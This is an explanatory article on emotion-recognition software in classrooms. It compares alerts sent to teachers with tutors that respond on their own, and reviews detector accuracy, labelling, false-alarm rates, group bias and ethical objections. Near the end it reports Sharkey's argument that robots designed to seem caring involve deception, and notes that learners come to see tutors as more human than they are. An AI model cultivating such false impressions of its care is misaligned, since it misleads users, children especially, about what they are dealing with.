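# Emotion recognition in classrooms: signals for teachers to follow up, or machines that respond on their own

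## What does it mean to treat an emotion reading as a cue for a teacher?

Emotion recognition in education uses software to estimate what students feel while they learn, based on their faces, their bodies, what they type or how they click through an exercise. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab were planning such a system for children by 2001, and firms such as Intel have since worked on versions for ordinary classrooms. People disagree about whether the software should respond to the student itself or give the estimate to a teacher, as a reason to look, perhaps ask the student about it, and then decide what to do.

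Suppose a twelve-year-old is doing fraction problems on a school laptop. She has entered two wrong answers, asked for a hint, and then done nothing for forty seconds. The webcam records her furrowed brow. The software computes from some mix of these signals that she is probably frustrated.

In one design, the software responds to the student itself, by giving her an easier problem or having a cartoon tutor console her. Affective AutoTutor, a research system that teaches physics and computer literacy by conversation, works roughly this way. *I Feel Your Pain*, a review by D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues of teaching software that responds to feelings, describes how the tutor tells a mildly bored student, in a sympathetic synthetic voice, that the material "can be kind of dull sometimes" and that it will help. The exchange takes a few seconds, and nobody else in the room needs to know about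 it.

In the other design, the girl's screen doesn't change, and a coloured mark appears beside her name on the teacher's tablet. He may see it at once or ten minutes later. If he walks over, he may find that she has misread a denominator, that she slept badly, or that she is concentrating and wants to be left alone. He may also already know that she always frowns at fractions. Yamamoto Ravenor (2023) points out in *AI-based facial emotion recognition solutions for education* that a furrowed brow can go with concentration, confusion or anger, or can be a habit that means nothing.

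### The terms

D'Mello and colleagues divide *affect*, a broad term for feelings and moods, into emotions, moods and traits. An emotion is brief and intense and usually has an object, as when a student is angry at a problem. A mood lasts longer, stays in the background and makes some emotions easier to trigger. A trait is a stable disposition, such as a hostile person's tendency to anger easily. Learning research deals mostly with boredom, confusion, frustration, delight and engaged concentration, and the review treats boredom and confusion as blends of feeling and thinking.

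A *reading* is a system's estimate of what a student feels at a given moment. An *alert* is a reading that the system reports to a member of staff. *Follow-up* is what a person does after an alert: looking, asking, helping, referring the student to someone else, or deciding to leave her alone, which counts because someone has considered her case. An *autonomous response* is a change of task, a message or comfort that the system gives the student without a person deciding on it.

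A response to an emotion reading is follow-up if a teacher decides whether to give it, and autonomous if the software delivers it automatically, no matter who wrote the words. *Stupid Tutoring Systems, Intelligent Humans* (Baker, 2016) describes Course Signals, a system that predicts which university students are at risk of failing and suggests the text of an email to their instructors. Sending that email is follow-up because the instructor chooses whether to send it. If a teacher records an encouraging video in September and the software plays it in November to every student with a "frustrated" reading, the response is autonomous, even though the teacher made the video.

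Readings come from several places:

- Face: camera software finds landmarks such as the mouth and eyebrows and matches their arrangement to a set of emotion labels, a method that McStay, in *Automated empathy in education*, thinks companies favour because it is easy to program.
- Body signals: sensors record heart rate, skin conductance, posture, gaze or how hard a child presses the mouse, and microphones add the tone of voice.
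- Software logs: a statistical model works from clicks, pauses, hint requests and wrong answers.
- Text: a program analyses the words that a student types, for instance in a conversation with an automated tutor.

*Biometric detection* estimates emotion from the face, voice, gaze, posture or body signals, while *log-based detection* uses the logs of learning software, without a camera or body sensor.

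### The chain from detection to outcome

A school that treats an emotion reading as a cue for a teacher depends on several steps, any of which can fail even if all the others succeed. The system must detect a state that the student is really in. The teacher must notice the alert, interpret it correctly (which mostly means working out the cause) and act. The student must then end up better off than if nobody had done anything.

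Emotion recognition software can flag a student who is frowning but not struggling, and it can miss a student who is struggling. UNC-ITSPOKE, a spoken physics tutor, gave extra explanation to students who answered correctly but sounded unsure. In a trial with 72 learners, students who received this help when they sounded unsure learned slightly more than two comparison groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. D'Mello and colleagues attributed much of the problem to errors in detecting uncertainty, which gave the tutor fewer occasions to respond. The tutor acted without a teacher, but a teacher who waited for the same signal would also have missed those chances to help.

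A teacher will miss even a good reading if it appears in a program they never open. This seems to be common. *Integrating Attendance Tracking and Emotion Detection for Enhanced Student Engagement* (2026) reports that most emotion-detection systems target online platforms or laboratories, and that developers often deploy the educational ones as standalone tools, unconnected to the attendance and session records instructors already keep.

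A teacher who sees that a student is "bored" still has to work out why. On the psychologist Reinhard Pekrun's theory of academic emotions, which D'Mello and colleagues use, students get bored when they see little value in a task, and also when it is far too easy or far too hard for them. A talk about why maths matters might help a student who sees no point in it, but it won't help one who is lost, and it may do harm. The review cites an experiment in which telling students of low competence how relevant maths was to their lives made them value it less, apparently because they found the message threatening. Chinese schools that piloted emotion monitoring had a similar difficulty with whole classes. McStay, drawing on a 2021 report by the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, says that the systems were unpopular with students and teachers, partly over privacy and partly because teachers could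 not act on the readings. A reading that a class has lost attention, for example, doesn't show whether the content or the delivery was dull.

Even a correct diagnosis may lead nowhere, since the teacher has perhaps thirty other students and may not know a good remedy. And a competent, well-meant action can still leave the student worse off. The clearest evidence for this concerns confusion. In two experiments with 63 and 76 learners, on-screen characters contradicted each other about whether a piece of research was sound. The contradictions improved later test scores substantially among learners whom they actually confused, and had no effect on the rest. A teacher who hurries to clear up every confusion might therefore take away some of the learning. (The learners in question could work their way out of the confusion, sometimes with the help of a short text. Hopeless confusion is another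 matter.)

The chain works only if all five links hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each link held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold for about 33% of the students who needed help (0.8⁵). Raising detection alone to 95% would increase that only to 39%. False alarms would also send the teacher to students who are fine. These percentages are invented because none of the work cited here measured all five links in one classroom, but they show why testing the detector alone tells us little about whether the whole chain works.

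An autonomous response doesn't depend on a teacher noticing the emotion reading, which is a large part of its appeal. But someone still has to interpret the reading. A designer who writes the rule "if frustrated, give an easier problem" has decided what a student's frustration means before meeting the student.

### From a companion for the child to a report for the teacher

The early plans did not include a teacher who would receive the emotion readings. Around 2001, Kort, Reilly and Picard proposed a computerised "Learning Companion" in *An Affective Model of Interplay Between Emotions and Learning*. It would track a child's affect and respond to it. (Picard, of the MIT Media Lab, had earlier coined the term "affective computing" for such work.) According to the project's own summary, reproduced in *Affective Learning Companion* (Downes, March 2001), the companion would occasionally prompt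 the child and watch for frustration and boredom "that may precede quitting".

The reasoning began from how people learn science and mathematics. Teachers usually present finished material and leave out the mistakes, so students who get stuck conclude that they are stupid, when getting stuck is a normal part of the work. Kort and colleagues drew learning as a loop on two axes, with unpleasant to pleasant feeling running across and discarding misconceptions to building knowledge running up. A child starts out curious, becomes puzzled as her idea runs into trouble, grows frustrated as she abandons it, recovers some hope, and comes round again with a new idea. The companion's response would depend on where in the loop she was:

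- While she was curious and exploring, it would do little or nothing.
- When she was puzzled, it would give hints, from gentle questions to outright answers.
- When she was frustrated and giving up a wrong idea, it would offer emotional support. Kort and colleagues called this the most challenging and uncertain case.
- When she was starting afresh, it would return to hints, questions and direct teaching.
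- When she broke through, it would mark the success in some way.

Kort and colleagues wanted children to learn that the bad stretch is part of the cycle and that they can get out of it. They did not aim to keep children happy throughout.

To find out what the companion should look for, the group planned to record children aged 6 to 11 playing puzzle games, using an eye-tracking camera, an ordinary video camera and a chair fitted with pressure sensors. They also planned to study what expert teachers notice and how they choose what to do next, so that the companion could imitate them. The 2001 papers report no results with children, and *Towards a Learning Companion that Recognizes Affect* (Kapoor, Mota and Picard, November 2001) still describes work in progress.

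Later tests of such systems had modest results. In 2007 Burleson and Picard tried a companion on 61 children aged 11 to 13 who were solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The on-screen character copied each child's expressions and posture after a four-second delay and told the children that the mind, like a muscle, gets stronger with effort. It made no significant overall difference to frustration, perseverance or motivation. Some effects appeared among girls, but each group had only seven or eight children, and D'Mello and colleagues call for a larger repeat. Affective AutoTutor did better in a trial that randomly assigned 84 learners to it or to the same tutor without the emotional responses. It helped students who knew little about the subject, but only in the second of two half-hour sessions. In the first session, it was less effective than the other version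 for students who already knew a good deal.

By the mid-2010s, researchers had built tutors that adapt to students' emotional states, but schools mostly used simpler systems. Baker, who had spent months building an on-screen character that reacted when students misused hints, observed that the adaptive tutors had mostly stayed in small studies. ASSISTments, one of the most widely used systems, gives fixed hints, moves a student on after three right answers in a row, and lets the teacher look up the next morning who got what wrong. Much of the field's ingenuity was going into reports for instructors, parents, counsellors and, in one case, regional coordinators, who used automatic estimates of student engagement to find classrooms where the teacher needed support.

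The change was never complete. Researchers still build tutors that respond on their own, and Baker writes that he continues to dream of them becoming common.

### How researchers state the principle

Baker gives the fullest statement of this approach. Researchers had usually thought that a model that detects boredom should trigger an automatic attempt to re-engage the student. Baker proposes giving the same information to people, either designers who can improve the software or instructors who can help the student that day. He calls this "intelligence amplification", a borrowed term, and says the reporting systems he surveys "place the ultimate decisions in the hands of a human being". He objects to automatic responses mainly because they are costly and brittle, which he thinks engineers could overcome, so his objection is practical and doesn't rule them out.

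Baker's argument relies heavily on the claim that "once informed, a human can respond effectively," which combines noticing, interpreting and acting into a single step. A page later he partly retracts it, granting that people vary in quality and that some responses to a report will be worse than others.

Yamamoto Ravenor takes a similar position, with a focus on teachers. The 2023 study sorts classroom technology into tools that create new, non-human teachers, such as intelligent tutoring systems (software that sets problems, follows each step a student takes and gives hints), and tools that make human teachers better. Facial emotion recognition belongs in the second group. The introduction describes existing "emotional" machines as more like sensory and analytic "prostheses" for teachers than replacements for them. That describes the tools' purpose, and the study did not test whether they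 work that way.

The same study also compares facial emotion software to a magnifying glass and to a translator that turns a mathematical description of a face into words. Translation involves some judgment, while a magnifying glass leaves all of it to the user. So a teacher who reads "frustrated" on a tablet is getting part of an interpretation along with the cue.

Yamamoto Ravenor asked 80 teachers in Japan, Romania and Zambia three yes-or-no questions. Only 3 said that they had no interest in how students feel about a lesson, but 28 would rather rely on their own eyes than use emotion recognition software, and 34 would not, as parents, agree to it monitoring their own child's face in class. The survey was short, and most of the teachers had probably never used such software, since it is rare in schools. Still, the answers suggest that many teachers care about their students' feelings but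 don't want software to help read them.

### Two jobs that "carer" runs together

People who defend keeping teachers involved often say that a teacher cares for students and a machine cannot. Caring here can mean adjusting the teaching to a student's passing emotional state, such as by slowing down, giving a hint, or setting harder work for a bored student. It can also mean looking after a child in distress, whose trouble may have nothing to do with the lesson.

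Yamamoto Ravenor clearly separates these. She argues that a typical teacher is not trained as a mental health professional, and that trying to change a student's general emotional state during a lesson goes beyond ordinary teaching and may do more harm than good. Software that detects general emotions may therefore suit other users better than teachers. D'Mello and colleagues, who build autonomous tutors, accept a similar limit for their own systems. They assume that a tutoring system cannot yet manage traits and long-lasting moods.

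According to Yamamoto Ravenor, there is no known way for a machine to tell from a face whether a student is upset by the lesson or by something else. Logs help a little because they tie the reading to a task, but a child who is miserable about home can also get her fractions wrong. Whoever follows up therefore has to work out the cause, since a hint about denominators would be the wrong response to that child. A teacher without clinical training can still see that she is close to tears, ask her one question and fetch the school counsellor.

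## How well can a system tell what a student feels?

Software that estimates emotions usually does better than guessing, even with students it has no earlier data on, but often only a little better. Even a fairly good frustration detector can produce more false alerts than correct ones, because most students in a class are not frustrated at any given moment, and a small error rate among them can add up to many alerts. Researchers also disagree about whether the software estimates a feeling or only predicts the label an observer would write down.

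### Building and testing a detector

D'Mello (2021), in *Improving student engagement in and with digital learning technologies*, divides the work into four steps:

1. Record signals while students work, such as video or clicks, and reduce them to *features*, such as the number of smiles in five minutes.
2. Collect labels for the same stretches of time, from observers or from the students themselves.
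3. Train a model, which means having an algorithm find the combinations of features that go with each label.
4. Run the model on new data, ideally from new students, and compare its labels with the human ones.

Testing on new students matters because a model can learn the quirks of the people in its training data. If the girl with the fraction problems appears in both the training and the test data, the model may learn to link her frown to "concentrating" and label her correctly every time, but still misread other students' frowns.

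Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues (2016), in *Using Video to Automatically Detect Learner Affect in Computer-Enabled Classrooms*, studied 137 students in an American school computer lab over two days. The students, most of them aged 13 to 15, played a physics game in which they drew ramps, levers and pendulums to get a ball to a balloon. Each monitor had a $30 webcam on it. Trained observers watched the students one at a time in a fixed order, using sideways glances for up to 20 seconds, and chose one of five labels for each: boredom, confusion, delight, engaged concentration or frustration. They considered the whole scene, including the student's posture, talk and progress in the game.

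Commercial software then estimated 19 facial muscle movements, such as a raised inner brow, in the few seconds before each observation. A second program measured how much the student's body moved. The researchers built a separate model for each emotion, trained each one on two-thirds of the students, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 150 random splits.

### What the earlier classroom tests found

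Bosch and colleagues scored their models by *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For frustration, AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random moment that observers labelled as frustration than to a random moment they labelled as something else. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.61 for boredom, 0.63 for frustration, 0.65 for confusion and 0.68 for engaged concentration. They did best on delight, at 0.87, which is the state that least needs a teacher's attention. Delighted students moved about and changed expression a lot, while concentrating students had fairly neutral faces.

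These figures are the best from 14 kinds of algorithm and several time windows, so they probably slightly overstate how well the method works. The software also found no usable face in 34% of the observations, because students turned away, put their hands to their faces, moved fast or sat in poor light. To fill the gaps, the researchers trained further models on the game's logs. These performed worse (a mean AUC of 0.57, against 0.67 for the face models), but a combination of the two covered 98% of cases with an AUC of 0.64. Encouragingly, models trained on one day scored less than two percentage points lower when tested on the other.

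Studies that use logs can be much larger because they need no camera. *Time to Scale* (Hutt, Grafsgaard and D'Mello, 2019) covered 69,174 students who used Algebra Nation, an online maths platform, over a school year. The platform asked students to rate 18 states, including boredom, confusion and curiosity, on a scale from 1 to 5, and collected 133,966 reports. Models then predicted each rating from counts of 22 ordinary actions, such as pausing a video or taking a quiz, in the preceding five minutes.

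Hutt and colleagues measured success by Spearman's rho, which compares two rankings. A rho of 1 would mean the model put the ratings in exactly the order the students did, and 0 would mean no relation. The models did worst on surprise (0.08) and best on happiness (0.34), and averaged 0.25 over the 18 states. At a rho of 0.25, the predictions account for about 6% of the variation in the ranks. That may be enough to find patterns across thousands of students, but it's a poor guide to how one of them feels. The platform had fewer than two reports per student on average, which left little chance to learn anyone's habits.

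### The labels limit what a model can learn

Bosch and colleagues used observers' labels of students' emotions, and Hutt and colleagues used students' own. The choice seems to matter a great deal, because the two kinds of label appear to capture different things.

In *Says Who?*, Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues collected both observers' labels and students' own reports from the same 124 American middle-school students, who spent two days of science lessons playing Crystal Island, a game about tracing the source of a disease outbreak. Observers labelled 82% of their observations as engaged concentration and 5% as boredom. When a character in the game texted students to ask how they felt, they reported being focused in 29% of their answers and bored in 32%. Some of this gap may come from timing, since the game sent most of its messages at milestones, while the observers circulated throughout.

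The researchers then trained one set of detectors on the observers' labels and another on the students' reports, using the same game logs for both, and ran the two sets on nearly 16,000 clips of 20 seconds each. The two sets' results correlated only weakly, with a rho of 0.09 for boredom, 0.16 for frustration, 0.01 for confusion and, at best, 0.24 for delight. Each set still predicted its own labels reasonably well, with AUCs between 0.67 and 0.80, so a developer with only one kind of label would not have seen the problem.

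Neither kind of label is clearly mistaken. A student can work steadily at something that bores her, and an observer will reasonably record "concentration". Students may also misname a feeling or prefer not to admit it. Zambrano and colleagues found that students with high boredom scores from the self-report model had less confidence in their abilities, while high scores from the observer model were associated with smaller learning gains (though only 46 students had usable gain scores). The two models seem to pick up different but real things about the student.

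Although a model can average out random errors in its labels, it can't learn a distinction that the labels leave out, and testing it against the same labels won't reveal the omission. If observers mistake quiet boredom for concentration, a model that reproduces their labels exactly will make the same mistake and still get a perfect score.

### What the newer accuracy figures measure

Newer systems are much better engineered but depend just as heavily on labels. In *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student-AI Tutor Dialogues* (2025), several language models estimate the feelings in what students typed to PyTutor, an AI tutor for introductory computing courses. The paper calls the resulting scores "proxies, not ground truth" and rules out their use in high-stakes decisions without human review.

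*Energy-Efficient IoT Application for Real-Time Multi-Student Emotion Recognition to Improve Classroom Interaction*, a preprint from Hanoi by Nguyen Nam, Dao Trong and colleagues (2026), reports 88% accuracy for a system tried in a primary school, a secondary school and a high school. Cameras feed a small computer in the classroom, which can find up to 50 faces at once and labels each as happy, surprised, neutral, sad, angry, disgusted or afraid. The list leaves out boredom, confusion and frustration, which are much more common in short learning sessions than most of the emotions it includes, according to a meta-analysis of 24 studies cited by Bosch and colleagues. The program weights the labels, adds them up across the class and converts the total into one of four states: active participation, attentive listening, passive presence or disengaged.

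The 88% is how often this single label for the whole class matched a label from human annotators. Three annotators watched the lessons in five-minute segments and labelled each segment using rules about visible behaviour. A segment counted as active participation if more than 60% of the visible students were speaking, raising their hands or working in groups, and as disengaged if more than 25% seemed inattentive. The annotators agreed closely, as expected when the task is largely to count visible behaviours such as raised hands. The figure suggests that software can often distinguish an active class from a disengaged one, but it doesn't measure whether software can identify what any student feels. Accuracy was lowest, at 78.5%, for disengaged classes, which are presumably the ones a teacher would most want to hear about.

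The system's labels for individual faces have a separate accuracy figure of 84.3%. Software proposed an emotion for each face, and educational psychologists reviewed it. Reviewers who see a machine's answer first may be inclined to accept it, which would raise the apparent agreement.

The preprint has other problems:

- It gives two contradictory rules for turning scores into states. Under one, a score above 0.64 means active participation, and under the other it means disengagement.
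- The second rule fits badly with the preprint's own description of an active class, in which 65% of expressions are happy and 25% surprised. With the published weights, and leaving out the smoothing and confidence adjustments, such a class would score about 0.66 and count as disengaged.
- It doesn't report keeping whole classes or schools out of the training data, so the models may have had the advantage of familiar rooms and faces.

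Nguyen Nam and colleagues are more careful in their discussion than in their abstract. They describe the output as a signal about the group that is unsuited to fine adjustments for individual students. They also concede that a student who looks angry or sad may be struggling productively with a hard problem.

High accuracy figures need the same scrutiny when the data come from the body. D'Mello (2023) notes in *Affect Detection From Wearables in the Real Wild* that surveys of wearable sensors list accuracies from 60% to 99% for stress, but that researchers lack a standard way to validate the systems.

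### Can a face show what someone feels?

In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, the best-known objection to reading emotions from faces. To infer anger from a scowl, they argued, you need to know that people usually scowl when they are angry, that they rarely scowl otherwise, and that both hold across people, situations and cultures. Their review found that people do scowl when angry, and smile when happy, more often than chance would predict. But people express the same emotion in very different ways, even within one situation, and the same facial movement can go with several emotions or with none. On this view, a scowl detected by software is not enough to establish that the person is angry.

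In an experiment that Bosch and colleagues describe, people pretending to be frustrated smiled in only 10% of cases, while people who really were frustrated smiled in 90%. A detector trained on actors would therefore tend to mistake a smiling, frustrated student for a happy one.

Alan Cowen and three colleagues replied to Barrett's group in the same journal. They argued that the dispute had focused too much on six emotions with one stock face each, and that people can distinguish dozens of emotions from the face, body and voice together. This is a fair criticism of the older research and of the Hanoi system, which uses the same six emotions plus "neutral". Their argument gives less support to classroom software, because viewers can agree on what an expression conveys even when the person making it doesn't feel that way.

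Developers can reply that a detector needs only a statistical tendency that holds among similar students doing similar work, not a universal facial expression of frustration. Bosch and colleagues trained on students playing a real game, not on actors. The features that went with frustration included a raised upper lip and parted lips, which they suggest may reflect a frustrated smile. Barrett's group accepted that such tendencies exist but denied that you can infer much from them about one person at one moment, and AUCs near 0.63 give little reason to disagree.

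The practical reply is also partly circular, because the observers who supplied the labels were looking at faces too, among other things. The software may agree with them because both interpret faces the same way, even if that interpretation is wrong. Log-based detectors trained on self-reports avoid this problem, but they appear to be less accurate, judging by the correlations from Algebra Nation.

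### Differences between groups of students

A detector could work for most students and fail for a minority. Bosch and colleagues checked for this by training models on students they perceived as white and testing them on everyone else, then doing the reverse. Average accuracy stayed about the same. The models for frustration and engaged concentration were somewhat less accurate on the other group, while those for confusion and delight were more accurate, which the researchers attributed to differences in how common each state was. These results are reassuring but limited, because the researchers guessed ethnicity from the videos and had to merge all the non-white students into one group. The test also relies on the observers' labels being correct. If observers see frustration more readily in some students' faces than in others', the model will learn the same bias and score well for reproducing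 it.

Bosch and colleagues also describe an earlier test in which Whitehill and colleagues trained an engagement detector on 26 Black students. Its AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.69 on white and Asian American students, but the test included only eight of them.

Detectors that use log data instead of cameras can also work poorly on students unlike those they were trained on. In 2014 Ocumpaugh and colleagues built log-based detectors for urban, suburban and rural students. Models trained on all three groups had an average AUC of 0.65, but models trained on one group and tested on another had only 0.52, barely better than chance. Jiang (2018) describes how deep learning at first seemed to improve emotion detection substantially, until evidence emerged that the models did not work for all populations. Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) had better results with data from Algebra Nation. In *Generalizability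 of Sensor-Free Affect Detection Models in a Longitudinal Dataset*, they found that models trained on one cluster of students performed about as well on others. The larger and more varied sample may explain the difference, as may the use of actions, like pausing a video, that mean much the same in any school. But the models' performance was modest across all the groups.

Culture and age affect facial expressions. In Hanoi, accuracy on individual expressions fell from 87% in the primary school to 82% in the high school. Nguyen Nam and colleagues suggest that older students' expressions are subtler and that Vietnamese norms call for restraint in formal settings. The study had only one school at each level, so other differences between the schools could also explain the drop. Researchers who label emotions by observation already take culture into account. According to Zambrano and colleagues,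 the protocol that they and Bosch's team used has separate coding schemes for seven countries, which its developers work out with local observers. A detector trained on American labels would need similar adaptation before a school in Hanoi relied on it.

There is much less evidence about neurodivergent students. Neither Bosch and colleagues nor Nguyen Nam and colleagues report separate results for autistic students or students with ADHD, but there are good reasons to expect more errors. A 2018 meta-analysis by Trevisan, Hoskyn and Birmingham found that autistic people make facial expressions less often and for shorter periods than other people, and that observers judge those expressions to be less clear, although they are no less intense. Movement is also likely to cause errors, because the signs of boredom in the physics game included fidgeting and turning the head from side to side, which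 some students with ADHD do while working hard.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

A detector typically gives each reading a score, and developers choose a threshold above which the score triggers an alert. Four terms describe the result:

- The *base rate* is how common the state really is.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of truly frustrated moments that trigger an alert.
- *Specificity* is the share of other moments that correctly trigger no alert.
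- *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are correct. The remaining alerts are false alarms.

The following numbers are illustrative. A system reads thirty students ten times each in a 50-minute lesson, which gives 300 readings. The student is truly frustrated in 15 of them, a base rate of 5%, which the observers of Crystal Island also recorded. The table compares a looser and a stricter threshold.

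| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 40% |
| Specificity | 85% | 97% |
| Correct alerts (of 15 frustrated readings) | 10 or 11 | 6 |
| Frustrated readings missed | 4 or 5 | 9 |
| False alarms (of 285 other readings) | about 43 | 8 or 9 |
| Total alerts | about 53 | about 15 |
| Positive predictive value | about 20% | about 41% |

At the looser threshold, the teacher gets about one alert a minute, and four out of five are wrong. Even with a specificity of 85%, false alarms outnumber correct alerts because 15% of the 285 readings without frustration is far more than 70% of the 15 with it. The stricter threshold cuts the false alarms to 8 or 9 but misses most of the frustration. Which threshold is better on a live display depends partly on how much the display interrupts the teacher. The base rate matters just as much. If 14% of readings came from frustrated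 students, as in the physics game, about 44% of the same detector's alerts would be right at the looser threshold.

Overall accuracy, which headlines usually quote, doesn't show any of this. It is about 84% at the looser threshold and 94% at the stricter one, while a system that never sent an alert would score 95%.

An alert that is right 20% of the time is still useful for some purposes. If 5% of students are frustrated at a given moment, a student flagged by the alert is four times as likely to be frustrated as one picked at random. That may justify a glance across the room, which wastes a few seconds if the alert is wrong, but it doesn't justify treating the reading as a fact about the student. D'Mello recommends against using such measures to evaluate students or teachers, partly because they are imperfect.

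The published results from the physics game imply something similar for real students. The frustration model caught 59% of frustrated moments but also flagged 37% of other moments, so only about 21% of its alerts would have been right. For boredom, which was rarer, the figure is about 6%. Bosch and colleagues were not tuning their models to alert teachers. A stricter threshold would probably have made a larger share of alerts correct, but the models would have missed more frustrated and bored moments.

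A detector's alerts can also be less reliable for one group than for another because the groups' base rates differ. Observers recorded frustration in 17.5% of their observations of girls playing the physics game and 7.4% of their observations of boys. If the frustration model had the same sensitivity and specificity for both, about 25% of its alerts about girls would be correct, compared with about 11% of its alerts about boys.

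## Why not let the machine respond by itself?

A wrong reading of a student's emotions harms nobody until a person or a program acts on it. People who want a teacher to decide what happens next usually argue that a teacher can check the reading by asking, knows the student's circumstances, can care about her, and has to answer for the result. These arguments have some force, but they are much stronger against software that changes a student's work or consoles her than against software that asks her a short question. In trials, tutoring software that responds on its own has helped some students and done little for others, or held them back. The best-known trials compared this software with versions that ignore feelings, not with a teacher who had the same readings.

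### Checking a doubtful reading

Suppose the teacher walks over to the girl with the fraction problems and asks, "How's it going?" She says she is just thinking, and he moves on. They each lose ten seconds to the mistaken reading. A program with the rule "if frustrated, give an easier problem" would have taken away a problem she was about to solve.

The argument assumes that readings are often wrong, that students can and will correct them, and that teachers will ask before they do anything drastic. The error rates support the first assumption, since only about 20% of alerts would be correct at the looser threshold in the earlier example. The second is less certain, because a student may not know what she feels, or may not want to say it in front of her friends. Teachers can't always tell by looking at her, either. D'Mello and colleagues point to research suggesting that people are rather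 poor at perceiving and responding to each other's feelings, and that they overrate their skill at it.

The best reply is that software can also ask students how they feel, as Crystal Island already does by message. D'Mello and colleagues mention two studies, with 56 trainee teachers and 35 college students, in which software gave empathetic responses to what learners reported about themselves, without trying to detect their emotions.

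So the argument shows that somebody should ask before acting on a doubtful reading, but not who should ask. A teacher has the advantage when the answer is unexpected. If the girl says that her grandmother is in hospital, he can put the fractions aside, while an on-screen question with three buttons probably has no button for that. A language model can reply to anything she types, but its reply may be fluent without being good.

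### How sure to be before acting

A simple rule shows how accurate a reading has to be before a response is worth giving. Let *p* be the chance that the reading is right, *B* the benefit of reaching a student in need, and *C* the cost of giving the same response to a student who doesn't need it. Acting gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. Doing nothing counts as zero. Acting is therefore worthwhile when

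*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or, rearranged, *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

Say that reaching a frustrated student is worth 10 units. A quiet look from the teacher costs little if she turns out to be fine, perhaps 1 unit. An unwanted change of task costs more, perhaps 5, because it interrupts her and may suggest that she can't cope. A short on-screen question might fall in between, at 2. (All these values are invented.)

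| Response | Cost if the reading is wrong | Worthwhile if *p* is above | Average gain per alert at *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's quiet look | 1 | 9% | +1.2 |
| Short on-screen question | 2 | 17% | +0.4 |
| Automatic change of task | 5 | 33% | −2.0 |

The rule favours responses that do little harm when the alert is wrong, whether they come from a teacher or a machine. When 20% of alerts are correct, the teacher's look passes and the automatic change of task fails. This doesn't by itself support leaving the response to the teacher, because the look does less harm than the change of task. The on-screen question, which is also automatic, passes too. A teacher who tells off a student for boredom she doesn't feel, or consoles her in front of the class, could easily do 5 units of damage, and then his response fails.

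The table also assumes that the teacher notices every alert. If he notices only one in three, his average gain falls from 1.2 to 0.4, the same as for a question that always appears. The table overstates the benefit of both the look and the question by counting the full 10 for each, when neither helps anyone unless something useful follows.

Asking the student first can justify a response that an alert alone would not. Suppose 80% of frustrated students and 10% of the others answer yes to "Are you stuck?" Out of 100 alerts, the 20 correct ones produce 16 yeses and the 80 false ones produce 8. The chance that a student who says yes is frustrated is then 16 in 24, or 67%, well above the 33% needed to justify a change of task. The calculation is the same whether a teacher or a program asks, unless students are more honest with one than with the other.

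The harm is harder to estimate than the formula suggests. D'Mello and colleagues warn that a single episode of intense embarrassment or anger can have lasting effects, for example when one unpleasant exchange with a tutor puts a student off the whole course. The looser threshold also produces about 53 alerts per lesson in a class of thirty, or nearly two per student, so a question that does 2 units of harm the first time may do a good deal more after a week of repetition.

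One way to deal with false alarms is to make them less disruptive. *Mindless Attractor* (2021) proposes this for people watching video lessons. When a viewer seems distracted, the system slightly disturbs the sound instead of showing an alert, so a false alarm barely interrupts someone who was paying attention. The paper also reports that some participants in a test of an earlier system, GazeTutor, never followed its alerts, which is a reason to doubt that alerts work even when they are correct. But a student can't refuse an influence she doesn't notice, and the rule doesn't account for this.

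Some support may not require reading students' emotions. In an experiment that D'Mello and colleagues describe, 93 people spent 45 minutes studying the American Constitution and Bill of Rights. Some were told to imagine that they were applying for a copy-editing job at a law firm and had to find the errors in the text. They reported more engagement and less confusion and frustration than a control group, and they learned more. They also learned more than people who looked for errors without imagining the job, so proofreading alone doesn't explain the result. If an activity like this helps most students and harms almost none, *C* is close to zero, and a teacher or a program can offer it to everyone without estimating what anyone feels.

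### Knowing the context

A teacher may know that the girl was ill last week, or that half the class argued at lunch. The argument from context is that the right response to a feeling depends on its cause, which the software's data rarely include but the teacher often knows or can find out. The evidence on boredom supports the first of these claims, since students can be bored for opposite reasons and a remedy for one kind of boredom can make another worse.

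The software, however, has context that the teacher lacks, including a record of which step a student got wrong, how long she paused and which explanation was on the screen when she looked away. GazeTutor, which taught biology, used an eye tracker to detect when a student had stopped looking at the lesson and then repeated the part she had missed, which a teacher across the room could not have done. Not every teacher knows every student well, especially in September or when covering for a colleague.

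The argument against letting the machine respond by itself is therefore stronger when the cause lies outside the lesson than when it lies in the exercise itself. The emotion reading doesn't reveal the cause, however, so it can't be used to assign trouble over fractions to the software and everything else to the teacher. A workable version might let the software give one hint and alert the teacher if the hint doesn't help.

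### Care as a relation between people

One objection would apply even if the machine detected emotions perfectly. Nel Noddings, an American philosopher of education, argued in *Caring* (1984) that care is a relation and not just a kind of helpful behaviour. The person who cares gives the other person her full attention, and for a time that person's needs become her own motive for acting. The relation is complete only when the person cared for recognises the care and responds to it in some way.

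If Noddings is right, and if software has no concern for anyone, a tutoring program that says it is sorry you are struggling has not cared for you, even if the words help. Amanda Sharkey, in *Should We Welcome Robot Teachers?* (2016), adds that designing a robot to seem to understand and care for people necessarily involves some deception. She also worries that children will become attached to such robots and have less contact with people. She rejects fully fledged robot teachers and gives robot companions a cautious welcome at most.

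One reply is that most responses in a lesson don't need care in this demanding sense. A good hint about denominators is just as useful from someone who doesn't care. Another is that alerting a teacher doesn't guarantee care either. A teacher who works through a list of coloured marks and says something encouraging at each desk hardly meets Noddings's conditions, and a student may well notice.

There is also some evidence that the appearance of care is linked to learning. In a follow-up analysis of the Affective AutoTutor trial, which tested a tutor that responds in a sympathetic voice, learners rated the tutors as more humanlike as the sessions went on. D'Mello and colleagues report that this change was larger for the affective version than for the plain one, and that the ratings strongly predicted how much people learned. The result suggests that simulated sympathy may be useful, but also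 that people come to see the software as more human than it is, which is what worries Sharkey.

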